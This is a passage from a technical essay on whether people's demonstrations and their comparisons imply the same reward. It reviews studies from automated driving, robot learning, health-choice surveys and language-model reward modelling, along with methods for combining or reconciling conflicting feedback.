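After each drive, the adaptive version of the system moved its planned speed halfway towards the speed the driver had chosen with the pedals. If the plan was 60 km/h and the driver accelerated to 70, the new plan was about 65. The researchers used the halfway point because people tend to overreact when they correct a system. They also applied the change slightly earlier on the road, to allow for slow reactions. When drivers used the lever to set a different speed, the system adopted their setting in full.

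The drivers' corrections agreed with their later ratings. Forty of the 43 drivers rated the adapted speeds higher than the original speeds, and the average rating rose from 3.1 to 4.1 out of 5. The share of driving time they spent overriding the system fell from 55% to 23%.

However, everyone tried the original system first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. The participants also knew that the systems adjusted to their preferences in some way. The study had no control in which drivers received speeds adapted to someone else's corrections, so it can't show whether the system learned each driver's preferences or what drivers in general prefer. Schwager and colleagues did not fit a reward or replay anyone's manual driving, so this study, too, only comes close to a cross-source check.

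Despite these mixed results, some recent methods assume that the way people drive is a good guide to the way they want a car to drive. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of human drivers to guide a search for the style a passenger prefers. This made the search faster in simulation, but the simulation doesn't show whether the recordings would help with a real passenger whose preferred style differs from the recorded driving. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states directly that people would expect an automated car's style to closely resemble their own habit. Its method uses rules to compare pairs of drives, so people have to make fewer judgements, but the comparisons also contain less evidence about what people want.

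### Robots that learn from both sources

Some robotics researchers combine demonstrations and comparisons to speed up learning, assuming that the two sources agree. In an early example from 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used both to learn a reward for Atari video games. Their method was model-free, meaning that it needed no model of how actions change the game, and it learned one collective reward instead of a separate one for each person.

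Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) considered this approach impractical for physical robots because collecting data from people controlling them is difficult and expensive. Their paper, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced DemPref, which uses one or a few demonstrations to narrow down the weights and then collects comparisons to refine them.

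In simulations, a single demonstration saved many comparisons. To match the accuracy DemPref reached with one demonstration and ten comparisons, a learner without demonstrations needed 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 in FetchReach, where a robot arm has to reach a goal. In FetchReach, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one, but better than starting with none.

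No people took part in this experiment, so the result does not show that people's demonstrations and comparisons conflict. According to the longer version of the paper by Bıyık and colleagues, the researchers chose a reward and simulated a user who had it. A computer generated the demonstrations by optimising that reward, and the simulated user answered the comparisons using the same reward plus noise. The extra demonstrations therefore did harm even though the shared-reward assumption was true by design.

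Palan and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations were of lower quality because good ones are harder to provide in FetchReach. A computer produced them, so this would have to mean that the optimiser found poor trajectories. Another possible cause is that the formula for the belief after demonstrations leaves out the denominator. Without it, the most probable weights always point in the same direction as the demonstrations' total features, whatever else the demonstrator could have done.

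For example, suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the demonstrator can produce features of (3, 1) or (1, 2). The first option has a reward of 2.6 and the second 2.2, so a perfect demonstrator chooses the first. The formula without the denominator favours weights in the direction of (3, 1), which are about (0.95, 0.32) and have a cosine similarity of only 0.82 with the true weights. One demonstration pulls the estimate slightly in that direction, which is better than knowing nothing. Three identical demonstrations pull three times as hard, so it takes more comparisons to bring the estimate back to the true weights.

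Palan and colleagues also ran a study with 15 people and a physical robot arm. Participants taught the arm to get as close as possible to a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each participant trained one robot with five demonstrations, controlling the arm from a keyboard, and another with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers then trained each robot on the resulting reward and showed it to the participants in a new layout. Participants judged that the second robot did the task significantly better (p = .02).

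The robots trained only on demonstrations often did not try to reach the goal. In several cases, the learned reward gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, which was closer to the robot in one of the new layouts than in training. A reward learned from what people did thus produced behaviour that they said was bad. This is close to a test of whether rewards learned from demonstrations predict people's judgements, and these rewards predicted them poorly.

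It is weak evidence of different preferences, though. Many participants had trouble controlling the arm, so their demonstrations may not have shown what they wanted. The demonstrations also came from a single layout, so they gave little information about how to trade off the goal against an obstacle in another position. Because the researchers told the participants what the task was, we can learn little from the study about preferences people already had.

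The same data could support a more direct test. Each of the 15 participants gave at least five demonstrations and answered 15 comparisons, for a total of 225 answers. We could compute how probable each person's answers are under the reward learned from their demonstrations, and how probable their demonstrations are under a reward fitted only to their answers. The paper reports neither score. With only about six demonstrations per person, individual results would be imprecise, but the scores could be averaged over all 15 people.

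One version of DemPref includes the person's own demonstration as an option in the first comparison, alongside two generated trajectories. How often people reject their own demonstration would be a simple measure of disagreement between the two sources. If they mainly prefer smoother versions of the same path, they probably lacked the skill to demonstrate what they wanted. If they prefer a path that goes around the other side of an obstacle, they may want something different from what they demonstrated. Palan and colleagues tested this version only with simulated users.

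### Hypothetical and real health choices

Health economists often use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical options that differ in features such as price, effectiveness or waiting time. Each person typically answers about ten such questions. Researchers fit a choice model to the answers and use it to predict whether people will accept a real treatment or service. Comparing these predictions with what the same people did tests whether stated preferences predict revealed preferences.

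Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, pooled six studies that had run this check, with 844 predictions in total. They report two measures of accuracy:

- Sensitivity is the share of people who accepted the real option whom the model had predicted would accept. The pooled estimate was 88%.
- Specificity is the share of people who declined the real option whom the model had predicted would decline. The pooled estimate was 34%.

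So the models correctly identified most of the people who accepted, but only a third of those who declined. The table compares predicted with real uptake, calculated from the counts that Quaife and colleagues give for each study.

| Choice | Predictions | Predicted uptake | Real uptake | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for sleep apnoea (two types) | 100 | 76% | 95% | 75% |
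| Hepatitis B vaccine for a newborn | 247 | 91% | 84% | 80% |
| Treatment for latent tuberculosis | 204 | 87% | 75% | 82% |
| Lifestyle programme for diabetes | 54 | 83% | 76% | 74% |
| Chlamydia screening | 111 | 81% | 96% | 81% |
| Health check at a pharmacy | 128 | 69% | 27% | 52% |
| All | 844 | 83% | 76% | 75% |

The models were right 636 times, an overall accuracy of 75%, but predicting that everybody would accept would have been right 638 times. The tuberculosis study was the only one in which the model did better than always predicting the more common choice. This is a demanding standard, since a forecaster would not know in advance which choice was more common. It is similar to the market-share model that transport researchers use as a reference.

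The models over-predicted uptake in four of the six studies and under-predicted it in the other two. Overall, they predicted 62 more acceptances than there were, but 54 of these came from the pharmacy study, so the total is a poor guide to what to expect in any one case.

### Why predicted and real uptake differ

Quaife and colleagues discuss reasons why people may say yes to a hypothetical option and no to a real one. Survey answers don't commit anyone to act. People may answer in a way that makes them look responsible, or that they hope will influence which services become available. They may also intend to do something and then put it off when the drawbacks become immediate, like the investor who favoured an investment only in advance. And a survey leaves out details that affect real choices, such as a long journey to the clinic.

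Some of these reasons can also work in the opposite direction. For example, people may be reluctant to say in a survey that they want a chlamydia test, which could help explain why more people had the test than the model predicted. The type of decision matters too. A single test takes one visit, but people have to keep taking treatment for latent tuberculosis, so they have many chances to change their minds.

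Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions can also cause over-prediction, even when preferences are identical in both settings. Suppose 100 people each have a 76% chance of accepting, both in the survey and in reality. The best single prediction for each person is "yes", so predicted uptake is 100%, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is zero, even though the model has everyone's probability exactly right. The log score avoids this problem. A forecast of 76% for each person scores −0.55 nats, the same as a model fitted to the real choices.

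A specificity of 34% therefore doesn't by itself show that what people say conflicts with what they do. The pharmacy result is harder to explain this way. If each person had a 27% chance of accepting the health check, the best prediction would have been "no" for everyone, but the model predicted "yes" for 69%. Either the survey answers reflected different preferences from the real decisions, or the survey left out something that affected those decisions.

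### The hepatitis B study

The largest of the six studies is Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*. It compared what Dutch parents of newborn babies said about vaccination against hepatitis B with whether they had their child vaccinated. According to the counts in Quaife and colleagues, the model predicted the following:

| | Vaccinated | Did not vaccinate |
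|---|---|---|
| Predicted to vaccinate | 191 | 33 |
| Predicted not to vaccinate | 17 | 6 |

The sensitivity was 92% (191 of 208) and the specificity was 15% (6 of 39). Of the parents the model expected to accept vaccination, 85% had their child vaccinated, compared with 74% of those it expected to refuse. That difference of 11 percentage points has a standard error of about 9, so the predictions may have carried almost no information about which parents would refuse.

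In the tuberculosis study, by contrast, 83% of the people predicted to accept treatment did so, compared with 22% of those predicted to decline. The two studies had similar shares of correct predictions (80% and 82%), but only the tuberculosis study clearly shows that people's answers helped to predict their own behaviour.

The hepatitis B study also had data on the real choices of only 247 of the 906 parents who answered the survey. If parents who vaccinated their child were easier to follow up, the sample would overstate real uptake and make the model look more accurate than it is. Quaife and colleagues found that specificity tended to be higher in studies that followed up a larger share of people, though six studies are too few to establish the reason.

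### Better models of noise and of differences between people

Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, repeated the analysis with research published up to July 2024. They pooled ten studies and found a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 52%. The area under the curve summarises both measures, and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. It was 0.81, compared with 0.60 in the earlier analysis.

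The improvement in specificity is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the later estimate (32% to 72%) overlaps the interval for the earlier one (23% to 46%). Results also differed greatly between studies. Sensitivity was higher for choices about prevention than about treatment, and specificity was higher when researchers ran the experiment in a clinical setting.

Specificity was also higher in analyses that used a more flexible choice model, which let the noise level vary, let preferences depend on people's characteristics, and let the value of declining differ from person to person. The last two features can improve specificity because a model of the average person tends to predict the same choice for everyone. Suppose accepting is worth 1 unit more than declining on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between people. About 25% of people would then be better off declining.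 The average model predicts that everyone will accept, while a more flexible model can use people's answers to identify some of those who won't.

Varying the noise level cannot directly change a yes-or-no prediction, but it can help indirectly. A model that accounts for some answers being noisier than others gives the noisier ones less influence on the estimated weights.

However, Zhang and colleagues compared results from different studies rather than fitting different models to the same data. The studies with the flexible model may have had other advantages, such as a clinical setting or a more familiar decision. To find out how much the model itself contributes, we would have to fit a simple and a flexible model to the same survey answers and score both on the same real choices.

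Running the health check in the opposite direction, using real choices to predict survey answers, would require a different kind of study. If everyone gets the same real offer and says yes or no once, researchers learn how many people accept but not how much they care about cost, side effects or travel time. A model fitted to those choices could not predict how people would choose between hypothetical options that differ in these features. Researchers would have to vary the real offer, for example by randomly assigning people to clinics at different distances or giving them different discounts. They could then estimate from people's choices how much those features matter to them, and use the estimates to predict the same people's survey answers.

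## What do these checks show for language models?

Developers usually train a chatbot on both demonstrations and comparisons. The demonstrations are answers that people wrote to sample requests, and the model learns to reproduce them in supervised fine-tuning. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer, to their choices. In the final stage of training, the chatbot learns to write answers that score highly. Zeng and colleagues ask why standard methods learn a reward only from the comparisons, when they could also learn one from the demonstrations.

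The cross-source check asks two questions here:

- Does the reward model score written answers above answers sampled from a language model?
- Does a reward inferred from written answers predict which answers people choose?

### Do reward models favour the answers people wrote?

The result we should expect depends on which model supplies the samples. For text, the demonstration formula usually includes a reference model, π_ref, which is typically the chatbot before its reward training:

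P(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(β_D R(x, y)) / Z(x),

where x is the request, y is an answer and Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers. The reference model gives gibberish a very low probability, so the reward only has to explain how people's answers differ from ordinary text. A chatbot that maximises the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, ideally follows the same formula. The size of the penalty then sets its coefficient.

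Suppose the scores of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A coefficient of β then raises the average score by β. If β_D is 0.5 for the writers and the trained chatbot's coefficient is 2, a single shared reward gives these results:

| Source of the samples | Coefficient | Written answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 64% |
| Perfect imitation of the writers | 0.5 | 50% |
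| Chatbot trained on the reward | 2 | 14% |

Losing to a reward-trained chatbot's answers is therefore not evidence that the written answers conflict with the comparisons. Losing to the reference model's answers would be more worrying, provided those answers resemble the range the writers might have given.

Early results with human judges fit this pattern. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), people compared machine summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. A model trained to imitate the posters' summaries won 43% of these comparisons. A model a tenth of the size, trained on a reward model, won 61%. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), raters also preferred a model trained on comparisons to one trained only on demonstrations. But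 the paper's main tests compared models with each other, so they are only indirect evidence about the human-written answers.

The Reddit users who wrote summaries may have had the same values as the raters but less skill or patience. Many people can recognise a better summary than they can write, just as people who crashed a simulated spacecraft could have recognised a good landing. Two other factors could also have affected the raters' preference: the writers and raters were different people, and the models had learned to write longer summaries. Length explains only a small part of the preference, because after Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for it, raters still preferred a larger reward-trained model's summaries about 65% of the time.

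To separate skill from values, researchers could ask writers to choose between their own answers and the model's, after enough time has passed for them to forget which is which. This is similar to how a DemPref user can reject their own demonstration. If the writers choose their own answers while other raters choose the model's, the two groups have different tastes.

### Why rewards are hard to infer from text

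Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, and without a reference model, long answers would dominate it. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000 times as many answers of 101 tokens as of 100. If every answer had the same reward, nearly all the probability would fall on the longest answers allowed.

To offset this, the reward would have to fall by log 128,000, or about 11.8, for every extra token when β_D is 1. Using that reward to predict comparisons, with β_C also 1, would give odds of 128,000 to 1 against an answer that was one token longer but equally good. The check would fail completely, but only because of how we counted the possible answers.

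A reference model removes this problem but can introduce another. Developers often use the fine-tuned chatbot as the reference, and it has already learned from the same demonstrations. If it imitates them perfectly, a flat reward explains the written answers as well as any other reward does, but it predicts a 50/50 choice in every comparison. The inferred reward therefore describes only what the reference model failed to imitate, and a score near chance may mean that the fine-tuning worked well.

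In the other direction, from comparisons to written answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the sum. DPO trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's log-probability, relative to the reference model, as that answer's reward, up to a scale and a constant for each request. The chatbot's probabilities for each next token already sum to one, so we can get the exact probability of a held-out written answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

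However, the comparisons may not determine that probability. Zeng and colleagues reproduce an example with three possible answers, in which people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 and the reference model never produces answer 3. A chatbot that always gives answer 1 and one that usually gives answer 3 satisfy the DPO objective equally well. If a person had written answer 3, its score would depend on arbitrary details of training.

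### Do inferred rewards predict choices?

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) says that comparisons are popular largely because annotators can easily produce them at scale. It argues that other feedback, including demonstrations, can carry more information in personal or open-ended tasks.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) infers rewards from example answers and tests them on pairs of answers, as does *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) and *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) try to recover the reward behind a model's training. None of the four papers tests a reward learned from answers that people wrote independently of any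 comparison.

| Study | Demonstrations | What the reward had to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng, Liu and colleagues | Conversations generated by ChatGPT | The better answer in benchmark pairs | 69.8% |
| Cai and colleagues | Answers that raters had chosen | Which of two answers raters chose | 59.0–70.5% |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Output of models trained to avoid toxic language | Whether a sentence was toxic | 84.2% and 88.5% |
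| Bou and colleagues | Output of models trained to be helpful | Which of two answers came from the trained model | 72.5% and 72.9% |

The method of Zeng, Liu and colleagues learns a reward from demonstrations alone. It alternates between training a reward model to score each demonstration above the current chatbot's answer to the same request and training the chatbot on that reward. This assumes that the demonstration is always better. With the Reddit summaries, raters would have disagreed with that assumption in 61% of the pairs involving the reward-trained model.

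The researchers tested their reward on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs in which one answer is meant to be better. The table shows accuracy before training, after two rounds of their method, and after two rounds of SPIN, an earlier method that also learns only from demonstrations.

| Category | Before | Their method | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 79.6% | 22.4% |
| Hard chat | 50.1% | 62.7% | 52.1% |
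| Safety | 62.2% | 48.9% | 52.0% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 87.9% | 29.1% |
| Average | 55.9% | 69.8% | 38.9% |

The results from Zeng, Liu and colleagues' method suggest that much of SPIN's disagreement with the benchmark comes from how SPIN represents the reward, rather than from a conflict between the demonstrations and the benchmark's judgements. SPIN calculates the reward from the chatbot's own probabilities, while Zeng, Liu and colleagues train a separate network.

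The method did worse on safety, where accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. The right answer to a dangerous request is often a refusal, so if the conversations contained few refusals, they provided little evidence of the value of refusing. That would be a gap in coverage, as with the driver whose recorded trips never went above 110 km/h.

The researchers also tested a reward on people's choices between Reddit summaries, and its accuracy rose with each round of training. But the 10,000 demonstrations came from a larger model that had been trained on human comparisons, so the comparisons had already shaped the demonstrations, and agreement between the two is much less informative.

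**Learning from chosen answers.** Cai and colleagues propose Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), which estimates a reward for every partial answer and a Q-value for each possible next token. Training makes the demonstrated tokens probable, keeps the rewards close to a prior, and keeps each reward consistent with the change in Q from one token to the next. One version learns only from the answers that raters chose. In five of six tests, it predicted raters' choices better than a Bradley-Terry model trained on both chosen and rejected answers. In one harmlessness test, for example, it predicted 70.5% of choices correctly, compared with 70.0% for the Bradley-Terry model.

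These results are a nearly perfect pass, but less convincing than they look because raters had selected the "demonstrations", so their preferences were already in the data. In five of the six tests, the figures also match, to two decimal places, those of a variant that does use the rejected answers. Another two variants match each other in five tests. Separate training runs would rarely produce such similar figures, so either these variants were effectively the same or the results contain an error.

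**Recovering a known reward.** Joselowitz and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to train two small language models to avoid toxic language. They then fitted a simple reward that scored the trained models' output above the original models' output. The main test measured how accurately this reward sorted sentences labelled toxic or non-toxic, although the paper describes its results as predicting human preferences. Accuracy for the smaller model was only about 50% when the initial training had gone badly, so a sound method can appear to fail if the demonstrations are poor.

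They also kept the reward from each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards sorted the sentences similarly well but gave them scores of very different sizes. A check that used log scores without refitting β could pass some of the eight and fail others.

Bou and colleagues estimate a posterior over reward weights instead of a single reward. They fit it in five batches, using each posterior as the prior for the next batch, and suggest that a widening posterior would indicate conflict or misspecification. With their normal approximation, though, the best-fitting posterior can never widen, even if a batch's answers contradict all the earlier ones, because the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave. To detect a conflict, we would have to score each batch before fitting it.

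Their helpfulness test used a reward model in place of people. Although that model guided all the training, the recovered reward got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong. A similar error rate in a check with real people would therefore not on its own be evidence of conflict. Accuracy also failed to reveal an important fault in their toxicity experiments. A chatbot trained on the reward from the first batch avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off mid-sentence. Training on rewards from later batches did not cause this.

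Some ways of improving the fit would make a conflict harder to find. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) give extra weight to pairs that the reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, and prove that this narrows the range of rewards that fit. This is sensible if every label is right, but in human data a pair that the reward gets wrong may be a rater's mistake or a sign of conflict, and forcing the reward to fit that pair would hide either one.

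Joint training has a similar limitation. AIHF, a method from Zeng and colleagues, fits one reward and one chatbot to the demonstrations and comparisons together. The method assumes that both kinds of data reflect the same reward, so even a good overall fit would not test that assumption.

### How the choice of measure can create a conflict

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compare what people say they value with how they rate answers in PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations. 1,396 participants first said how important they found seven attributes of an AI's answers, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models, seeing up to four answers to the same message. PRISM contains no demonstrations, so it can't show whether people write the kind of answer they would choose, but it does show how a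 poor measure can make two sources seem to disagree.

The researchers tested whether people who considered an attribute important also gave it more weight in their ratings. They measured each attribute in three ways. The results below are in points on the 100-point rating scale, for a one-standard-deviation increase in both the attribute and its stated importance.

| Measure of the attribute | Extra weight | Standard error |
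|---|---|---|
| One text feature chosen to match it | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Twelve text features, weighted to match people's perceptions | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The first measure was crude, and using it alone might lead us to conclude that people's priorities have nothing to do with their ratings. For factual content, it counted numbers and capitalised words. These counts had almost no relation to how factual participants found an answer, so someone who values facts would not necessarily prefer answers with higher counts.

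The measure based on perceptions is also flawed, because it describes each model as a whole rather than the particular answer, and models that scored well on one attribute usually scored well on the others. But general quality alone doesn't explain the result. The extra weight was 0.93 when the researchers tested this measure by itself, and it fell to −0.06 when they paired each priority with the wrong attribute.

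A reward with hand-picked features could fail the way the driving reward without vibration did. If accurate answers from chatbots contain many numbers but accurate answers from people don't, the weight on numbers learned from comparisons will differ from the one learned from demonstrations.

PRISM also shows that running the check on individuals would take more than a few conversations per person. Its participants had a median of six. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Their simulations produced similarly low correlations even when the simulated people had stable differences in taste. If two halves of someone's ratings can't predict each other, we shouldn't expect that person's writing to predict them.

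### Length and style

Length had the strongest link to ratings of any feature in PRISM, although the survey had no question about it. Among answers to the same message, and after adjusting for the model and the other features, answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher. The figure was 1.9 for lists and headings, and −2.1 for language typical of refusals. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual, so some may have wanted the detail while others may have taken length as a sign of quality.

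People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. How they prioritized the seven attributes relative to each other did not predict this weight. A conflict between stated priorities and choices may therefore disappear if we ask people about the specific feature, such as length.

Demonstrations add another complication because lengthening an answer takes effort. Suppose an extra paragraph is worth 1 unit to a reader but takes 0.8 units of effort to write, and β is 1 in both sources. The same person will choose the longer answer in 73% of comparisons but write the extra paragraph only 55% of the time. To test this explanation, we could give people a draft that already contains the paragraph and let them delete it with one click. If they keep it about 73% of the time, effort explains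 the difference.

The two rewards may differ on formatting for a simpler reason. If people type their answers into a plain text box, few will add headings or bullet points, so their answers will contain little information about whether they like such formatting. A reward inferred from those answers could easily mispredict choices between formatted and unformatted text.

One remedy is to give length and formatting separate weights in each source, as with braking in the three-contrast example, and share the other weights. Another is to score comparisons separately when both answers have similar length and formatting. If the reward learned from written answers predicts those choices well but fails on the rest, the disagreement is probably about length or style rather than content.

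## What should a learner do when the check fails?

A program still has to act when its demonstrations and comparisons fail to predict each other. How it should use the two depends on whether they differ only in noise, conflict on a few features, or conflict on most features.

### When only the noise level differs

If the scale test shows the same weights at different noise levels, the two sources don't conflict, and the program can fit one set of weights to all the data with a separate β for each source. Transport researchers do this routinely. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026), for example, fits shared tastes to real trips and survey answers, with a separate scale for the survey.

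In simulations with very noisy feedback, Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β for each kind of feedback produced much better rewards than using the usual default of 1, and nearly as good as using the true value. They also showed mathematically why it is safer to err towards a low β. If a person always picks the best option, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards whatever β the program assumes. But if the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose someone demonstrates a trajectory that is two units worse than the best one. Under the true reward, that choice has a probability of at most 14% if β is 1, and at most two in a billion if β is 10.

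β also affects which feedback to ask for next. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative when people are nearly optimal, but comparisons are more informative when people are very noisy, even if β is the same for both. A noisy demonstrator may produce trajectories that reveal little about the reward, whereas the program can choose a pair of trajectories to test a specific question. In their seven-person study, fitting β helped especially when the program chose which kind of feedback to request.

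Fitting β cannot correct a systematic bias, though. When the simulated people were biased, a program given the exact bias often did far better than one that only fitted β.

### When a few features conflict

A contested feature can have a separate weight in each source, as braking did in the three-contrast example. *Influence of introducing high speed railways on intercity travel behavior in Vietnam* (2018) uses a model of this form for real and hypothetical trips. Applied to rewards, it is

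R_D = w·X + u_D·Y and R_C = μ(w·X + u_C·Y),

where X holds the features with shared weights, Y holds the contested ones, and μ is the relative scale.

Fitting completely separate weights wastes information if the disagreement is mild. Partial pooling instead assumes that the two weights differ by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Each source then influences the other's estimate, but less than under full pooling. The table applies this to the driver from the earlier example, whose trade-off between distance and speed was 0.4 in comparisons and 1.0 on the road.

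| Method | Trade-off in comparisons | Trade-off on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.40 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.30 |
| Partial pooling, τ = 0.5 | 0.46 ± 0.19 | 0.86 ± 0.26 |
| Full pooling | 0.58 ± 0.17 | 0.58 ± 0.17 |

We still have to decide which estimate a car should use. If the two weights on a feature differ because people want more space as passengers than as drivers, an automated car should use the passengers' weight. If we don't know why they differ, the car needs more evidence about that feature.

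*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes how a robot can choose comparisons to fill gaps left by demonstrations. The robot sorts features into three groups: those it learned well from the demonstrations, those the person neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes that weights in the third are close to zero. It then picks the comparisons it expects to be most informative, which tend to be pairs that differ in the neglected features.

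In simulations with a robot arm, this method beat standard comparison learning by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten. In a study with 12 people, the robot also learned better rewards when it told them which feature it was unsure about. However, the researchers gave participants their objectives and the robot the correct grouping. The method also deals with neglected features rather than contradictory evidence. To use it after a failed check, we would put the conflicting features in the second group.

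Wrongly treating a feature as neglected makes the robot discard good evidence and perform worse until new answers replace that evidence. Focusing people's attention too narrowly can also hurt performance. When the simulated people considered only one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then fell, because their answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

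### When the sources conflict broadly

In the flight example of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice's words and her bookings imply different weights for both features. Her choice depends only on the ratio of the two weights, which is the dollar value of an hour. That value is $9 based on her words and about $0.11 based on her bookings. The averaged weights put it at $1, which is why they selected a flight that is not the top choice under either source.

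The table shows which flight is best for each value of an hour. The last two columns show the probability that each flight is best, first if we multiply the likelihoods, and then if we treat every weighted average of the two sets of weights as equally plausible.

| Value of an hour | Best flight | Multiplied likelihoods | All averages equally plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $0.25 | $1, 9 hours | Under 0.001% | 13% |
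| $0.25 to $1.33 | $2, 5 hours | 92% | 46% |
| $1.33 to $3 | $6, 2 hours | 8% | 22% |
| Over $3 | $9, 1 hour | Under 0.001% | 19% |

Multiplying the likelihoods practically rules out both of the flights that the evidence supports. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the program should keep all four flights in play and ask Alice before booking. They list four properties that a combined distribution over rewards should have:

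- It includes every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other. For the flights, this adds (−1, −1) and (−9, −9) to the two originals. The idea is that each source may be wrong about a few features, but probably not the same ones.
- It includes every trade-off between those of the two sources.
- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution lead to it too.
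- The behaviours favoured by the two sources are about equally common.

These properties can conflict. The first protects against errors in either source, while the third relies on what the sources have in common.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours rather than weights:

1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
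2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each has probability b of coming from an agent that follows the first source's reward, and otherwise comes from one that follows the second's.
3. Fit a single reward to the whole set, as if one person had produced it.
4. Repeat to build up a distribution of rewards.

Each fitted reward produces average feature totals that are a mixture of those from the two original rewards. So an agent with the same β that follows any reward in the distribution earns, on average, at least as much true reward as it would by following the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is modest, but no method can guarantee more if either original reward might be entirely wrong.

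Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't run MIRD on the flights, but doing so reveals a weakness. Suppose half of the simulated bookings are the $1 flight and half are the $9 flight. A reward makes these two equally attractive only if its weights on price and hours are equal, and makes them better than the two flights in between only if both weights are positive. The fitted reward therefore gives higher scores to more expensive and longer flights. It meets the guarantee on the original four flights, but a learner using it would choose a ten-hour flight for $10 if one became available.

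MIRD has the third and fourth properties but lacks the first two, which matter most when a program will use the reward somewhere new. A variant called MIRD-IF simulates behaviour from all the rewards in the first property. It has the first, second and fourth properties, but only a weak form of the third.

The researchers tested both in a small grid-world kitchen. The agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and could not undo any of these steps. It avoided actions that would prevent it from doing well under other plausible rewards.

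In one test, the first source strongly favoured cake, the second strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. MIRD made dough, which kept cake and toast possible. MIRD-IF left the flour unused to keep pasta possible too, because both strong preferences could be mistaken and pasta could be best. Either response is reasonable, depending on how much we trust the sources.

In another test, both sources favoured cake. Multiplying bell-curve likelihoods still left about a 22% chance that cake was bad, so the agent using that method didn't make one, while the agents using MIRD and MIRD-IF did. Those two were also the least likely to let a large reward for toast outweigh a small one for cake, although they sometimes did nothing.

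These results come from five runs per setting in a toy environment, with linear rewards and no human data. The researchers also did not test how well the distributions work for choosing questions, which is what they are needed for in the flight example.

The learner can also keep the two rewards completely separate. *LEMUR* (2026) does this for two simulated teachers with different priorities. In a simulated running task, it kept over 90% of the performance achievable with the true rewards, even when one teacher weighted two goals 90 to 10 and the other weighted them 10 to 90. But it learned a separate behaviour for each teacher, whereas Alice needs only one flight.

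*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) treats each source as following a distorted version of one shared reward, and limits how much distortion can accumulate over time. This approach would suit sources that are usually right, but probably not a person whose habits always contradict their words.

If the demonstrations and comparisons come from different people, a wide distribution may be unavoidable. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* shows that, in its model, such data determine only a range for the answer, because they don't link each person's statements to that person's choices.

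### The case for learning jointly without a check

Separate estimates have a drawback when the sources agree, because neither can use the other's data. In the MAVRL experiments, Baur and colleagues learned one reward from simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and "stops", where a supervisor halts the agent. They scored behaviour on a scale where random actions get 0 and near-optimal ones get 100. In a grid world with a cliff, joint learning scored 100, while averaging separately learned rewards scored 55.

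Brown and colleagues also found that learning from demonstrations and comparisons together worked better than learning from demonstrations first and then refining the reward with comparisons. But they generated all the feedback from a single true reward, so their experiments couldn't show what happens when the two sources conflict. A rough warning sign of conflict is that their method's total loss stays at or above log 2. If the loss falls below log 2, the learned reward agrees with every piece of feedback, which is impossible when the feedback is contradictory. The sign is only rough because a single careless answer can also keep the loss from falling that low.

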